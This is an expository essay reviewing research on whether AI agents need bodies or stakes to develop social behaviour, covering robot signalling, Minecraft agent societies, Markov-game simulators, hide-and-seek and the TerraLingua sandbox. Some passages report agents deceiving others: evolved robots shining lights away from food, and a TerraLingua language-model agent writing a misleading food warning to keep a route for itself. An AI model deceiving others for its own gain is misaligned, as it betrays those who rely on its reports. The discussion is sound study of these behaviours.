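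A more relevant result they cite, from Yoshida and Man, is that simulated agents helped each other only when their internal states were coupled. The agents learned by trial and error to keep their own energy at a healthy level. In some versions, an agent could see how its partner was doing. In others, the partner's distress also reduced the agent's own well-being. Agents learned to share food with a hungry partner only when the partner's hunger reduced their own well-being.

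Yoshida and Man's results are good evidence against the idea that internal embodiment by itself produces care for others. The agents had internal states to regulate in every version, but in most cases this only gave them a reason to look after themselves. The helping came from the link between one agent's state and another's. Yoshida and Man built in that link, so by the standards used for emergence, the motive for helping was seeded, and the agents learned only how to help.

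The argument from minds to societies is therefore partly sound. If artificial agents felt each other's losses, they would probably help more. But the argument applies only to helping and similar behaviour. It is no reason to think that agents need internal states to agree on a name, divide up work or run an election.

Social behaviour may not require a physical body. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'* explains that an AI system's internal variables could track uncertainty, confidence or processing load instead of copying human biology, as long as they persisted and influenced what the system did. A program on a server could have such variables. Kadambi and colleagues call this "embodiment", though it does not require a body in the sense of something with limbs.

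### Ma and Narayanan on grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan accept that a model that only manipulates text lacks something, but they think it lacks *grounding*, the tie between symbols and things outside them that gives the symbols meaning. Someone trying to learn Chinese with only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese can look up any word but will find only more words. To learn what any of them means, the person has to connect at least some of the words to something that isn't a word. Ma and Narayanan argue that having a body is one way to make such connections, but not the only way.

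They define intelligence as having four properties, which they chose by comparing five well-known definitions, and then ask what each property requires.

**Motivation.** An agent with a goal has to rank some situations above others. Symbols don't come with a ranking, so something else has to supply it. Some theorists think the ultimate source is the struggle to stay alive, which would make life necessary for intelligence. Ma and Narayanan answer that survival is just a hard, long-lasting goal in a changing environment. A digital environment could in principle set an equally hard goal.

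**Prediction.** This needs neither a body nor grounding. Language models predict text extremely well from its statistical patterns alone.

To learn what causes what, an agent has to act and see what changes. Watching is not enough, because two things can occur together without one causing the other. The environment needs consistent rules, but it can be digital. For example, a program that edits a file and reruns a test is learning what the edit caused.

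To learn from experience, an agent must be able to tell better results from worse ones and adjust its behaviour to get the better ones. Programs that learned chess and Go by playing against themselves can do both, and they reached a superhuman level without bodies.

Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment, because three of the four properties require grounding and none requires a body. The argument holds if the list of properties is right, but it is weaker for anyone who thinks the list is incomplete. Ma and Narayanan deliberately leave out feelings and consciousness, which they treat as features of human intelligence in particular. Their definition therefore allows an algorithm that cares about nothing to be intelligent, and Kadambi and colleagues would reply that caring is what they are worried about.

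Ma and Narayanan concede most to the objection that digital worlds carry too little information, because they consist of discrete symbols while the physical world is continuous and detailed. They make three replies. First, digital samples can reproduce a continuous signal exactly if there are more than twice as many samples per second as the signal's highest frequency. A compact disc, for example, takes 44,100 samples a second, which is enough for frequencies of up to 22,050 cycles a second, slightly above what people can hear. Second, human senses have limited resolution, so a human observer loses nothing when detail too fine to perceive is left out. Third, combining text with images and sound conveys more than any of them alone.

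These replies are about recordings, which don't respond to what an agent does. By Ma and Narayanan's own account of causes, an agent has to be able to intervene and see the result, so a digital world would have to react in detail to whatever the agent tried. They recognise that this is hard to build. They consider the shortage of detail a practical problem rather than one of principle, but write that because of it artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems. They also concede that a body may be the only workable way to learn physical intuition, such as a feel for how objects fall or slide.

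### Grounding and social behaviour

Ma and Narayanan's argument is about single agents. They mention socialising only once, in a list of things that people find easy and computers find hard, alongside grasping objects and recognising emotions. They then argue that intelligence doesn't need physical intuition. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether social abilities need it.

Their distinction is still useful here because social facts are grounded in an unusual way. A banknote's value, unlike a stone's weight, depends almost entirely on whether other people will accept it. In the naming game, the letter M meant nothing at the start. It gained meaning because other agents used it and matching them earned points. For each agent, the other agents were the world outside its own symbols, and they behaved consistently enough for it to learn from them. A group can therefore ground its conventions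 in its members' behaviour, even in a sandbox with nothing else in it.

Some shared patterns can form around things that don't exist, such as the caves and hidden treasure in the stories that spread among Takata and colleagues' agents. Grounding would have mattered if the agents had tried to act on the stories. For example, agents who agreed to meet at the cave would not find each other if each imagined it in a different place.

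A norm with a sanction requires more, because a punishment has to have a real effect on the agent that receives it. If one agent announces a fine and no account balance changes, no one has been punished. But the balance can be a number in a file. In the Artificial Leviathan simulation, which Chen and Chen discuss, agents farm, trade, rob each other and negotiate, and some come to obey others. They have possessions, social positions and memories of the results of their actions, but no bodies that sense and move. Their obedience is based on who holds the resources.

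Other social behaviour depends on bodies. Defending a territory, forming a queue and carrying an injured companion require members that take up space. Human groups also rely on glances, posture and tone of voice, which text conveys poorly. The concession about low-bandwidth worlds therefore matters most for the transfer reading. A text-only sandbox probably leaves out much of what holds a human group together, but it may leave out little that matters among software agents, which normally deal with each other through messages and files.

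### Robots that signalled honestly and robots that deceived

If differences in social behaviour came from bodies, groups with the same bodies should develop similar social behaviour. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) describe an experiment that can be used to check this in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*. They put colonies of ten small wheeled robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source, which the robots could tell apart only when very close. Robots gained points near the food and lost points near the poison. Each could switch on a blue light that the others could see.

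The researchers did not program the robots with a purpose for the light. A small neural network controlled each robot, and a string of numbers, the robot's "genome", set the network's connections. The genomes were random at first. In every generation, the researchers selected the genomes that had performed best, recombined them with small random changes, and tested the results in a new generation of robots. They repeated this for hundreds of generations in a computer simulation, with 100 colonies in each run and 20 runs for every version of the experiment.

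Communication does not arise easily in this way. As *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* explains, a signal and the response to it are each useless without the other, so evolution can easily discard whichever appears first. Here, crowding got communication started. Robots that had found food stayed there, so even randomly flashing lights were more common near the food, and robots that moved towards blue light ate more.

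The outcome depended on two things the researchers varied, relatedness and the level of selection. Relatedness was high when all robots in a colony shared the same genome and low when their genomes were unrelated. For the level of selection, the researchers chose parents either from the colonies with the best total scores or from the individual robots with the best scores.

| | Robots in a colony are clones | Robots in a colony are unrelated |
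|---|---|---|
| **Best colonies reproduce** | Signals help the colony find food | Signals help the colony find food |
| **Best individuals reproduce** | Signals help the colony find food | Robots light up away from the food, and the colony does worse than one without lights |

In all three favourable cases, a robot benefits from helping others. Helping a clone spreads the robot's own genome, and when colonies are selected as a whole, each robot gains from the success of the others. An unrelated robot under individual selection gains nothing by helping, and because room around the food was limited, guiding others there brought in competitors. These robots evolved to shine their lights away from the food, but the others mostly kept following the light.

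In all four cases, the robots had the same wheels, sensors and blue light, and the arena didn't change. Whether they informed or deceived each other depended on whether their interests coincided. Yoshida and Man's result fits this pattern, since helping appeared only when one agent's distress became another's problem. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* similarly concludes from later work in the field that a group does its task better the more closely each robot's interest matches the group's welfare.

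Every colony had bodies, so the experiment doesn't show that bodies are unnecessary. The bodies took up space, which made the early flashes informative and later put honest signallers at a disadvantage. If the bodies could have passed through each other, the colonies might never have developed signals. But a designer could reproduce both effects in a world without bodies, for instance by letting only eight agents at a time draw on an account and showing everyone where messages come from.

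Floreano and colleagues also found something that resembles a convention. Some colonies evolved to light up near the food and others near the poison. Signalling food worked better, but colonies that had evolved to signal poison rarely switched, because a robot that started lighting up near food would have driven away neighbours that had evolved to avoid the light.

A body can also give a group something to communicate about. In *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* (2016), simulated robots on an island had to find each other to reproduce. Their signals were meaningless for a long time. Then a signal appeared that varied with the sender's north-south position, and the population began to reproduce more successfully. Agents without a location would have had no use for that signal. Since the robots were simulated, a virtual body was enough to give the signal meaning.

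### Specialisation in Minecraft

The robots in these experiments had simple controllers and no human language. In 2024, the start-up Altera reported Project Sid, which gave language model agents virtual bodies in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things. Project Sid is an early example of a large agent society, and more recent models would probably behave differently.

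In one experiment set in a game, 30 agents started in the same village with the same instructions to survive together and make the village efficient. Nobody assigned jobs, but over time the agents' goals diverged and they took on roles such as farmer, miner, guard and builder. Their actions partly matched these roles. Farmers, for example, spent their time collecting seeds and preparing land.

Altera's agents each ran several modules at the same time. Some handled social information, such as what an agent believed about another's intentions and whether the two got on. When Altera removed the social modules, specialisation largely disappeared. The agents' roles became more alike, and agents didn't keep to them for long.

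Agents without social modules still had bodies in Minecraft and could walk, dig and plant as before. So a virtual body in a fairly rich world was not sufficient for a division of labour, and the ability to keep track of other agents made the difference. Altera did not test agents that had the social modules but no world, which would have shown whether the body was necessary.

Several things in the experiment were seeded. The designers set the goal of building an efficient village, which strongly encourages agents to divide the work. The social modules directed each agent's attention to the others. The roles were also familiar from the model's training data, since farmers and guards are common in Minecraft villages and in stories about medieval towns. But no agent could have learned from training how many farmers this particular village already had. If anything was emergent, it was how the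 roles were distributed across the group.

In Project Sid's other well-known experiments, the designers built more of the social behaviour in. Agents paid a tax and voted on changing it, but Altera had written the tax law and the voting procedure, and had added agents to argue for or against the tax. A parody religion spread from town to town after Altera created priests to preach it.

### A simulated agent that can die

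Chen and Chen built an agent meant to have all three characteristics Birhane and McGann describe, then removed them one at a time. They call the combination "synthetic linguistic agency". Their agent is much simpler than a language model. It has four possible actions, each with fixed wording, and it learns by keeping count of how others respond.

The agent starts with 350 points of health, which can only go down. In each encounter, a partner makes a request, politely or in a businesslike way. The agent can stay silent, refuse and ask for protection, answer and ask for protection, or answer and propose an exchange. The partner then either protects it or doesn't. At full health, an unprotected encounter reduces health by about 4 points. Asking for protection takes another 0.25, and answering takes 1.75, including the request or offer that goes with it. As health declines, every kind of damage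 grows, up to nearly double.

These numbers determine when it is worth speaking. If the agent answers, its partner will protect it with probability p. The agent therefore loses about 1.75 + 4(1 − p) points on average by answering and 4 by staying silent, so answering is better if p is above roughly 0.44. Refusing and asking for protection is better than silence if p is above about 0.06. The agent doesn't know these probabilities, so it estimates them from its past encounters, giving more weight to requests with a similar style and adjusting for the particular partner. It then chooses the action that it expects will give it the longest remaining life.

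Chen and Chen raised agents in two opposite social worlds. In one, partners tended to protect an agent that answered a polite request with an appeal for help and a businesslike request with an offer of exchange. In the other, they tended to protect an agent that did the reverse. After 60 encounters, the agents had learned opposite habits, which they applied to new requests from new partners. Agents raised in a third world, where style made no difference, had no common habit, so the habits came from each agent's social history.

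The body had a smaller effect. When Chen and Chen moved an agent from good health to the brink of death but kept its memories the same, about 5% of its choices changed. Switching the partner's tone from polite to businesslike changed about 13%. The small effect of health is not surprising, because damage grows in the same proportion for every action, so the order of the options hardly changes until death is very close.

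Next, 200 adult agents each continued separately under three sets of rules, and a later repeat used another 200. Under the first set, agents were mortal and damage carried over from one encounter to the next. Under the second, agents suffered damage, but their health returned to its earlier level before each new encounter. Under the third, their health never changed, and they collected points in an external score instead.

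In the continuations where the experimenter restored health after each encounter, the agents kept their learned habits. They still responded to tone as their history had taught them, and the right expression still made partners more likely to protect them. Encounters no longer affected an agent's later health, but this follows from restoring it each time. Chen and Chen nonetheless present the effect on later health as the distinctive contribution of precariousness.

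The surviving habits suggest that this kind of social learning can work without lasting bodily consequences. The agents acquired the habits during mortal lives, so the experiment doesn't directly show that an agent without a body would acquire them too. But the equations strongly suggest that it would, because the agent doesn't use its health to estimate its partners' responses, only to decide what a response is worth.

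The experiment also had no society. Each agent dealt with scripted partners that didn't learn from it or from each other, so the results are about how one agent adapts to a social environment that the designers wrote.

Chen and Chen also identify six earlier systems that meet their three criteria. Several are groups of language model agents in simulated worlds, where the agents have health or energy, talk to each other and can die. If these simulated bodies count, then agents in sandboxes already have the bodies they were supposed to lack. A defender of the body requirement could reply that they don't count because only something that physically maintains itself is truly precarious. But that would also exclude an ordinary robot, which doesn't produce and repair its own parts, so the requirement would then be life. Chen and Chen acknowledge this stronger standard and say that their agent doesn't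 meet it.

A living body could matter because it gives an agent something to lose, and therefore a reason to care about what happens, but an agent can also have something to lose without a body.

### Comparing groups with and without bodies

None of these experiments compares a group of language model agents that have bodies with an otherwise identical group that doesn't. Such a comparison is hard to make because putting agents on a map gives them more than bodies. It also determines who meets whom, since agents that are far apart can't talk, and it gives them new things to do and talk about. If a group in a simulated town developed roles and a group in a chat room didn't, any of these differences could be the reason.

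A researcher could separate the effects of having a body from the effects of contact with other agents by recording every meeting in the town, then arranging the same meetings in the same order between agents that have no map. Another group could get a written list of the tasks the town offers. Takata and colleagues varied the range of messages, which changed the agents' contact with each other but not their bodies.

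Kadambi and colleagues have proposed tests for internal embodiment. In some of them, one agent's internal state affects another's, and the researcher checks whether the agents help each other. These tests would also need a control in which the agents have internal states that are not linked. Without it, a positive result could mean that having internal states makes agents helpful, or only that agents help when another agent's trouble also harms them, as Yoshida and Man found.

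## How a designed environment limits what agents can do together

A map is only one part of an environment. Two simulated towns with identical streets and residents could develop different social lives if only one let its residents reread old messages.

### The parts of an environment

The *state* of an environment is everything that is true in it at a given moment, such as where the agents are, how much food is left and which notices are on the board. Agents change the state by taking actions from their action space. For a world with one agent, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) writes the probability of each possible next state as P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), where sₜ is the current state and aₜ is the agent's action. With several agents, the effect of one agent's action also depends on what the others do at the same time. For example, if two agents reach for the last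 apple, at most one gets it.

Agents usually observe only part of the environment's state. The same survey describes Collab-Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which each agent controls different supplies and has different information, so the agents have to talk and pass supplies to each other to finish a dish. If every agent could see and reach everything, they would have much less reason to talk.

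The environment also determines which agents meet, and when. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues looked at about 110 papers for *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* and found a strong bias towards simplified environments that suit language models. Most systems run their agents in a fixed order or in simple parallel rounds, whereas people act at different times and interrupt each other.

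What agents can do together also depends on how long information lasts. In the naming game, an agent remembered only its last five encounters, so it couldn't have held a grudge over anything earlier. A written record can outlast its author, which lets agents that never met influence each other.

Agents may also be able to change some of the rules, as with the tax in Project Sid, but usually within a larger set of rules that they can't change.

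### A simulation as a Markov game

A *Markov game* is a mathematical description of several agents acting in a shared world. The next state depends only on the current state and the agents' current actions. Anything from the past that still matters, such as an unpaid debt, must therefore be part of the current state or of an agent's memory.

Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, apply this framework to language model agents. For N agents and T time steps, they define a simulator as

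Sim = (E, G, C, {Mᵢ, Oᵢ, Aᵢ, Pᵢ, Uᵢ, Rᵢ}, D₀, Sch, Vis, Tr),

where the symbols in curly brackets exist separately for each agent i. The right-hand column below applies the definition to two imaginary agents, Ada and Bo, who fish in the same pond.

| Symbol | Meaning | At the pond |
|---|---|---|
| E | Possible states of the environment, including resources and institutional settings; eₜ is the state at time t | The number of fish, the time of day and this morning's count |
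| G | Possible networks among the agents; gₜ is the current one | One link, between Ada and Bo |
| C | Conditions from outside the simulation, such as a new policy; cₜ is the current one | The weather, which stays the same |
| Mᵢ | Possible mental states of agent i, such as beliefs and memories | Memories of earlier catches |
| Oᵢ | Possible observations of agent i | A number of fish |
| Aᵢ | Action space of agent i | Catch any number of fish, or none |
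| Pᵢ | Policy, which turns observations and mental state into an action; a language model supplies it, and ℓᵢ stands for the model version, prompt and tools | Catch half the fish you see |
| Uᵢ | Rule for updating agent i's mental state | Remember today's catch |
| Rᵢ | Reward or cost that follows from an action | One point per fish |
| D₀ | Probabilities of different starting conditions | Always 12 fish and no memories |
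| Sch | Scheduler, which picks the set Iₜ of agents that may act at time t | Both at once, or Ada and then Bo |
| Vis | Visibility mechanism, which gives each agent its observation and produces vₜ, a record of who sees what | A live count or the morning's count |
| Tr | Transition, which produces the next state and network | Subtract the catch; overnight, each remaining fish becomes four |

Each time step has five stages. Vis gives the agents their observations, and Sch chooses who may act. Each active agent then picks an action,

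aᵢ,ₜ ~ Pᵢ(· | oᵢ,ₜ, mᵢ,ₜ; ℓᵢ),

which means that the model draws the action at random, with probabilities that depend on what the agent sees, what it remembers and how the designers have set it up. Next, Uᵢ updates the agents' mental states. Finally, the world changes:

(eₜ₊₁, gₜ₊₁) ~ Tr(· | eₜ, gₜ, cₜ, aₜ), where aₜ stands for all the agents' actions.

Suppose Ada and Bo act at the same time. Both see 12 fish and catch six, and the pond is empty for good.

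Now suppose Ada goes first. She sees 12 fish and catches six. Bo sees the remaining six and catches three. The last three become 12 overnight, and the same thing happens every day, so Ada always catches twice as many fish as Bo.

In a third version, Ada still goes first, but Bo sees only the morning count of 12. He tries to catch half of that, so he takes all six remaining fish and the pond is empty again.

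Ada and Bo follow the same policy every time. The scheduler and the visibility mechanism caused the differences in their catches, but someone who read only a log of those catches might decide that the agents were greedy in the first version and that Ada dominated Bo in the second.

The definition also clarifies what it means for agents to change the rules. Li and Tao include institutional settings and enforcement strength in eₜ, so agents can change a tax rate if Tr contains a way to do so, but they can't change Tr itself. The number of agents is also fixed, so a world with births would need to start with inactive agents that become active when they are born.

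### When the rules do the work

Li and Tao argue that researchers often credit agents with effects that come from the environment. They think many simulations model society as a network of agents exchanging messages and leave out rules, prices, enforcement and the systems that control who sees what. The same population can behave very differently under different moderation policies or voting rules, even if nobody's preferences change.

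If a social network shows everyone the posts that already have the most likes, a few agents will become famous even if none of them cares about fame. A researcher might report that the agents developed a hierarchy, when much of it came from sorting posts by likes.

Starting conditions can have a similar effect. To simulate a new law, designers often describe it in every agent's prompt. Li and Tao point out that this treats the existence of information as awareness of it. In a real country, some people hear about a law late or never, so the designers have already assumed part of what they meant to find out.

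A recommended approach is to change one part of the environment at a time, reword the prompts, repeat the runs and report the full spread of results. If a hierarchy disappears when the feed becomes chronological, the feed's ranking probably caused it.

Li and Tao rely on argument and cite other simulations, but run no experiment of their own. This is better evidence that environments *can* produce apparently social effects than that they often do. They also write about agents as stand-ins for people. For someone studying a network of software agents, the ranking system is part of the subject, though it still matters which effects come from it.

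Li and Tao argue that even a realistic agent needs realistic information and incentives, in response to researchers who think sufficiently human-like agents would produce realistic group behaviour without much attention to the environment. The pond case suggests Li and Tao are right, but also that the agents matter. If Ada had asked Bo how many fish he planned to catch, the two might have saved the pond under any schedule.

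A second objection is that fully specified rules would bring back the rigidity of older simulations and leave language models only to describe a process the designers had fixed. Li and Tao acknowledge this tension, but reply that leaving rules out only moves the assumptions into prompts and turn-taking, where they are harder to find. That is a good reason to write the rules down, but it doesn't address the worry that fixed rules, written down or not, prevent anything new from happening.

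### Worlds that change with their agents

Chen and colleagues have this worry about static sandboxes. They want simulations in which scenarios keep changing, agents and environments change each other, and agents can revise their own roles. They write that simulations rarely include the collapse of an institution or the slow drift of a culture, and that the ones that do usually keep it within narrow rules.

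Chen and colleagues propose making unpredictability a design goal and judging agents partly by whether they outgrow the tasks they started with. In a world designed this way, agents could invent new kinds of work, ways of communicating and values.

Unpredictability alone is a poor measure of this, because a world with random storms is unpredictable even if its inhabitants never learn anything. Unpredictability also makes it harder to trace causes, and Li and Tao want to make that easier. The two proposals are still compatible, because designers can specify exactly which parts of a world agents may change and then let agents change those parts however they like.

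Chen and colleagues' paper is also a position paper and doesn't compare a static world with a changing one. Their claim that static worlds stifle emergence could mean that such worlds make some behaviour impossible, or only less likely.

### The designers' menu

The case for impossibility is simple:

1. Agents in a sandbox can perform only the acts in its action space.
2. The designers chose the action space.
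3. So nothing can emerge that the designers didn't put there.

The first two statements are true, but the third doesn't follow. The rules of chess list how each piece moves, and players have spent centuries discovering openings that aren't in the rules. Most social acts similarly consist of simpler acts combined with what the participants know and expect.

In a hypothetical snowy village, agents can only walk, talk and clear paths. Goods cannot pass from one agent to another, so theft is impossible. On Monday, Vera clears the path to the well because Olek has promised to do it on Tuesday. On Tuesday, Olek stays at home. He has broken his word and owes Vera a morning's work, although the action space contains neither promises nor debts. Vera can leave his path uncleared next time and warn the neighbours about him.

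For this to happen, Vera and Olek need more than the three actions the village allows. They also have to recognise each other, remember what they agreed, and value a clear path. If the designers hid the villagers' names, Vera could still take the same three actions, but she could no longer tell who owed her anything.

A defender of the argument could say that the environment allowed agents to talk, and that promising is a kind of talking. By that reasoning, any environment with free conversation would allow everything that agents can put into words, and the argument would no longer rule out very much.

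Agents can also appear to have a social life when they only talk about one, as with the alliance of explorers that Takata and colleagues' agents described. A promise matters if agents behave differently because someone made it, kept it or broke it.

### Hide-and-seek

The best-known example of agents surprising their designers predates language model agents. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), a team of one to three hiders played against a team of one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

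Hiders gained a point at each moment when no seeker could see any of them, and lost a point when a seeker could see at least one. Seekers received the opposite score. The hiders had the first 40% of each game to prepare while the seekers couldn't move. Neither team received points for using boxes or ramps.

The agents learned by reinforcement learning over hundreds of millions of games, in this order:

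1. Seekers chased hiders, who ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters by moving boxes together or against walls and locking them.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to get over the walls.
4. After 10 million more, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the playing area and locked them there before building.
5. By 380 million games in total, seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter.
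6. Hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building.

Baker and colleagues had expected the contest to end once hiders locked the ramps away. They hadn't realised that seekers could ride boxes. The program let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and gripped it could move the box with it. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* says the company did not know its environment supported some of the strategies.

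The agents learned to ride boxes by combining two actions they already had, moving and grabbing, with an effect the designers hadn't foreseen. So even in a world without language, a fixed menu of actions doesn't necessarily limit agents to behaviour the designers expected.

The experiment also does well on the usual tests for emergence. The agents had no human writing to copy strategies from, and the designers did not reward them for handling objects. For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents without opponents and rewarded them for reaching unfamiliar situations, and those agents moved boxes around with no apparent purpose. Competition seems to have pushed the agents to develop new strategies, since each one gave the other team a new problem.

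Hiders divided some of the labour within teams, often fetching separate boxes for a shared shelter. When they had to lock the boxes before the seekers could move, teams of two locked 25% more than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Cooperation was useful, but the gains were much smaller than the increase in team size.

When Baker and colleagues randomised the layout less, the agents went through fewer stages, and hiders sometimes just carried boxes around as shields. This supports Chen and colleagues' view that a fixed setting limits behaviour, although here the designers, not the agents, supplied the variety.

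Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to stop at six stages because the game had a limited number of useful strategies. The hiders and seekers kept what they learned because training changed their networks. Language model agents, whose weights normally stay fixed during a run, have to store their discoveries elsewhere.

### Writing in a world of scarce food

*TerraLingua*, from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, starts twenty agents on a grid of 50 by 50 squares with 50 units of energy each. They lose one unit per step and gain energy by eating. An agent dies when it runs out of energy or has lived for 100 steps. An agent can also spend energy to produce a child, which inherits a slightly altered version of the parent's personality. A run lasts at most 3,000 steps, or 30 full lifetimes.

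Agents can move, reproduce, and give energy to a neighbour or take it from one. They can also create artefacts, short texts that stay in a square for as long as the author chooses. Other agents can read, rewrite, carry or destroy them. At each step, an agent chooses one action and may send a message to everyone nearby. It sees only its current surroundings and a short note from its previous self, so most lasting knowledge has to be stored in the artefacts.

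The designers listed taking energy as an action, which made theft possible, but agents also performed several social acts that were not listed. One agent promised five units of energy to anyone who reported a new source of food. Another left a text called FoodWarning1, which warned that food was scarce in the south. It wrote in its reasoning that it wanted to mislead others and keep the route clear for itself. Agents also claimed territory and offered each other alliances.

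A group of agents can build an institution out of actions it already has, but it can't give itself a new physical power by writing about one. Two of the texts show this. The first described an "energy share hub" that would supposedly transfer ten units when someone activated it, which couldn't work because artefacts have no physical effects. The second described an "energy sharing portal", with instructions to use the ordinary action for giving energy, which could work if enough agents followed them.

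Late in one run, an agent wrote a text ordering all agents to report to a particular square and threatening those who refused. Agents then wrote other texts calling for independence and free cooperation, and a later one threatening destruction for unauthorised collaboration. The dispute took place more than 25 lifetimes after the start, so none of the original agents were alive. Agents could have carried out the threats, since they could take energy and destroy texts. The texts don't show that anyone obeyed.

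After each run, Anthropic's Claude language models read the logs, labelled behaviour using a fixed list and traced which artefacts had influenced others. They found cooperation, shared rules and specialised roles. The designers had partly seeded the roles by giving agents personality traits. One guide, for example, suggested that agents high in openness should explore and neurotic ones should look after safety.

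### Changing the world and the instructions

*TerraLingua*'s main value here is that it compares a main version with seven variations, each run five times. The figures are averages.

| Version | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | – | Lasted 1,671 steps; 5.3 texts per agent |
| Long memory | Agents saw the last 20 steps instead of one | Lasted 755 steps; 2.8 texts per agent |
| No personality | Agents had no personality traits | Texts about as complex as in the main version |
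| No motivation | The prompt contained only the rules of the world | Lasted 1,590 steps; 2.3 texts per agent |
| Creative | The prompt encouraged agents to create and innovate | Lasted 108 steps; 9.6 texts per agent |
| Artefact cost | Each text cost ten units of energy | Simpler texts; about four communities per run |
| Inert | Agents could write texts but not read them | Lasted 2,251 steps; 3.3 texts per agent |
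| Abundance | Food was plentiful and evenly spread, and agents saw the last 20 steps | Lasted 419 steps; 3.7 texts per agent |

The creative prompt produced the most writing per agent and the shortest-lived populations. Agents were told to balance creativity with survival, but they mostly edited texts and neglected food. The logs recorded only about two births for every hundred agents. No agent could live for more than 100 steps, so populations that lasted 108 steps continued for only 8 steps beyond their founders' maximum lifespan.

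The environment was not to blame for the collapse, because the map, the food and the available actions were the same as in the main version. The world could support a population for many generations, but one paragraph of instructions was enough to prevent that.

The instructions also affected how much agents wrote. In the main version, the designers told agents that they had no set goal, suggested that they might explore, cooperate, compete or fight, and hinted that artefacts had effects to discover. When the designers removed these instructions, populations lasted nearly as long but wrote less than half as much per agent, so a good part of the writing was a response to the prompt.

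**Unreadable texts.** The inert version is the closest thing here to a test of Chen and colleagues' claim. Agents in the main version could change the world for later generations by leaving texts, while agents in the inert version could write texts but no one could read them.

Agents built on earlier work much less in the inert version than in the main one. The longest chain in which one text influenced the next averaged 51 texts in the inert version and 175 in the main one, even though inert populations lasted longer. The inert groups also had the least division of labour and collective memory, and their members took energy from each other far more often.

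But a chain of 51 is surprisingly long for texts that nobody could read. Agents may have passed ideas on through conversation or their own notes. The models used to trace the influence may also have produced false links, in which case some links in the other versions are doubtful too.

The labelling models found cultural norms slightly more often per group in the inert version than anywhere else. *TerraLingua* suggests that these norms didn't last because nothing preserved them. That is plausible, but a count of norms doesn't measure how long they lasted. Agents evidently didn't need shared writing to form something that looked like a norm, but they did need it, or something similar, to develop long traditions.

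When food was abundant, groups fought over territory more than in the other versions, and some agents took energy from those who entered the areas they defended. The populations also died out early. This version's longer memory may be partly responsible, since longer memory shortened runs even when food was scarce. The long-memory version differed only in having less food, and its populations lasted 755 steps, compared with 419 in the abundant version. The extra food therefore did not help populations last longer. With five runs of each version and large differences between runs, it is hard to say more.

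*TerraLingua* takes the long-memory result to mean that cultural growth depends on storing knowledge outside the agents, not on giving each agent more memory. The runs with longer memory were shorter and produced less, which supports this. But their longest chains of influence averaged 200 texts, more than in the main version, so more memory didn't hurt every part of cultural growth.

### Open-endedness

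A process is *open-ended* if it keeps producing new things, retains some of them and builds on them without settling into a final state. Biological evolution and science are the usual examples. A machine that prints random letters isn't open-ended, because it always produces something new but never builds on it.

Hide-and-seek was not open-ended in this sense, since it had only a few good strategies and the agents probably found them all. The naming game left even less room for anything new. A text in *TerraLingua* can be 500 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of one. Even a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens would allow 10²⁰⁰⁰ different texts, which is more than any population could ever write.

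An environment that leaves room for new things doesn't guarantee that agents will produce them. Most texts in *TerraLingua* scored zero for novelty, and in the main version only about 0.2% reached the highest range. The paper compares this with human technology, in which a few inventions support much copying and many small improvements. Long chains of influence fit that comparison. But populations in the main version lasted 1,671 steps on average and usually went extinct, so they can't show that growth would have continued indefinitely. The evidence that culture accumulates over generations is stronger than the evidence that it can grow without limit.

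The new texts also never changed the physical world, so an agent could write a better guide to finding food but could not invent farming. As a next step, *TerraLingua* proposes artefacts that contain working code or alter the environment. Agents could then build a tool, use it to reach new resources, and face problems that did not exist before the tool was built. This is much closer to what Chen and colleagues have in mind.

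### Impossible and merely rare behaviour

A small world can make some social behaviour impossible. Agents can't steal goods if goods can't pass from one agent to another. They can't develop personal reputations if they never learn who did what. If all records and memories vanish after each encounter, no agreement can last until the next one.

Other limits only change how often a behaviour occurs. The inert version of *TerraLingua* had some division of labour, but less than other versions. Theft was possible in every version, but was much more common when agents couldn't read each other's texts. A short run may therefore contain no examples of a behaviour that the environment makes rare but still allows.

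Researchers can test whether the environment is preventing a behaviour by adding a scripted agent that performs it. For example, if no agents enforce a rule, researchers can program one to punish offenders and see whether the punishment has any effect. If it has none, the environment is making enforcement ineffective, and running the simulation for longer won't help.

If the scripted punishment works, the environment allows enforcement, and the question becomes why the other agents don't attempt it. They may not be able to see the offences, punishing may use too much energy, or the prompt may have directed them to other activities, such as writing poetry. Two other possible causes would remain on a larger map. *TerraLingua* attributes the rarity of conflict among its agents to training that makes language models cooperative, while Downes and colleagues would suspect that the agents have no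 interests to defend.

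## Whether agents need something to lose

Agents in *TerraLingua* died when they ran out of energy, but they rarely fought over food. One possible reason is that a language model loses nothing by dying in a simulation. Downes and colleagues argue that language model agents have no *stakes*, meaning lasting consequences for their own future, however harsh their environment is.

### Payoffs, consequences and interests

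Suppose a computer program plays poker. Its instructions set each chip's value at a dollar, but every player gets a fresh pile before each hand. The program then has a *stated payoff*, a number that nothing later depends on. If its chips carry over between hands and it has to leave the game when they run out, its choices have *lasting consequences*. It still may not care whether it leaves. To care, it needs an *interest of its own*, meaning a preference for some outcomes for itself that doesn't come from its instructions.

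Lasting consequences are easy to build with a bank balance or internal embodiment. An agent's interest in those consequences is harder to detect, but one practical test is whether its preference stays the same when the situation is described differently. A player who needs their money for rent will try to keep it whether the host calls the evening a game or a tournament. The test concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't depend on whether the agent feels anything.

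### The argument from prediction

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Cooperation, defection and norm enforcement exist only among parties whose interests can conflict.
2. Learning to predict text doesn't give a model an interest in the interactions it predicts.
3. So groups of language model agents can produce emergent patterns, but not cooperation, defection or norm enforcement.

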